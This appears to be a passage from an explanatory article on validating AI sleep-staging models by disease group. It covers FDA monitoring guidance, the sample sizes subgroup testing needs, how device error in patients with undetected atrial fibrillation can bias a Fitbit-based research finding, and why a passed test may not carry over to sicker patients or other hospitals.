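No test before approval can include every patient who will later use a device, so FDA encourages manufacturers to monitor performance afterwards. A monitoring plan should cover changes in patients, incoming data and user behaviour, and describe how the manufacturer will respond. But most AI devices come through FDA's 510(k) route, which is for products similar to one already on the market, and the draft says the agency generally doesn't require such plans for devices that take this route.

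Monitoring by disease group is slow. Suppose a sleep clinic sees 1,000 patients a year, of whom 50 have COPD. Detecting a 2-point gap takes about 156 patients with COPD and 640 without, so the clinic would need just over three years to see enough patients with COPD. Experts would also have to label all 796 nights, which is the work the model is meant to save.

The clinic can track some warning signs without labels, such as how often the software rejects recordings from COPD patients, or whether the model's average confidence for these patients drops after an update. These signs are quick and easy to check, but they don't measure how accurate the model is.

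### When the model's errors become research findings

A model's errors also matter when researchers use it to compare patients with other people, as the radio-wave study did for REM sleep. For any sleep measure:

observed difference = true difference + (average error in people with the disease − average error in people without it)

The errors cancel only if their average is the same in both groups. If the averages differ, a larger study narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove the bias.

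In *Sleep patterns and risk of chronic disease as measured by long-term monitoring*, Zheng, Annis and colleagues (2024) studied 6,785 people in All of Us, a US research programme. Participants shared their health records and nearly 6.5 million nights of data from Fitbit wristbands. Each extra percentage point of REM sleep was associated with 14% lower odds of a later diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, and each extra point of deep sleep with 13% lower odds.

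Fitbit estimates sleep stages from heart rate and movement, both of which heart disease can affect. Some participants may have had undiagnosed fibrillation. If it caused the Fitbit to miss REM sleep, low REM readings would seem to predict a disease that they already had.

The error wouldn't have to be large, because one percentage point of REM sleep is only about 4 minutes in a typical 6.7-hour night. The largest validation study that Zheng and colleagues cite found that Fitbit underestimated REM sleep by 11.4 minutes. If it underestimated REM sleep by 20 minutes in people with undetected fibrillation, they would appear to get 8.6 minutes (about 2 percentage points) less than others, even if they slept identically.

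The researchers tried to check for this by comparing participants diagnosed with atrial fibrillation with others of similar age, sex and body mass index, leaving out people with pacemakers. Their wristband data didn't include heartbeat irregularity, so they estimated heart rate variability from the average heart rate in each five-minute period. Variability didn't differ significantly between the groups over the whole of sleep or waking time, but it was slightly lower in the fibrillation group during REM and deep sleep.

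This is weak reassurance. Fibrillation makes the intervals between beats irregular, but a five-minute average at 70 beats per minute covers 350 beats, which removes most of that irregularity. The diagnosed participants may also have been in normal rhythm on most nights, since more than half of the fibrillation patients in the WatchPAT study were in normal rhythm on the night of their test. And the check didn't compare the wristband's sleep stages with polysomnography, so it couldn't detect errors in the stages.

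Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that low REM or deep sleep may be a sign of undetected fibrillation or poor heart health. Coronary artery disease was more common in the fibrillation group (30% against 11%), so poor heart health is a serious possibility. They excluded diagnoses made in the first 180 days, which removed some people who were already ill, but fibrillation can go unnoticed for longer than that.

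They also argue that any bias in the wristband's estimates would probably stay the same in one person over time. A constant bias wouldn't affect a comparison of someone's sleep this year and last year, but it could still distort comparisons between people. The error could also change as a person's heart disease develops. It would be better to record polysomnography and an ECG in some participants with and without fibrillation, and measure the wristband's error in each group.

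### How much to rely on a passed test

The best argument for testing by disease group is that it finds large failures with few patients and little work. With 35 patients in the disease group, 640 in the comparison group and the usual spread of 8 points between patients, a test has about a 95% chance of detecting a 5-point loss of accuracy. A loss as large as the one in Bangalore's stroke patients would show up in a handful of people. If the recordings already have labels and diagnoses, the test takes almost no extra work. If they don't, labelling 35 nights takes 35 to 105 hours. Developers therefore have little excuse for skipping the test, and a hospital learns more from knowing that a model has passed than from its average accuracy alone.

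A pass applies only to patients like those in the test. Suppose a developer tests 250 people with COPD and 250 without, and allows accuracy to be up to 3 points lower in the COPD group. Ten of the COPD patients have severe disease, and the model is 30 points less accurate in them but unaffected in the other 240. The observed gap is about 1.2 points, with an upper confidence limit of about 2.8, so the model passes. If a clinic that treats only severe COPD bought the model because it passed, the model would be 30 points less accurate in that clinic's patients.

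A pass at one hospital does not guarantee a pass at another. The drop in accuracy that Chen, Li and Lin found in unfamiliar places would more than outweigh a small gap between disease groups at the original site. The test also does not cover unrecorded diseases or combinations of diseases too rare to form a group.

A hospital whose patients are sicker than those in the published test can run its own small test before doctors start relying on the model. A test of 35 patients with severe COPD would be large enough to reveal a 30-point drop in accuracy, but too small to show that the drop was less than 2 points.
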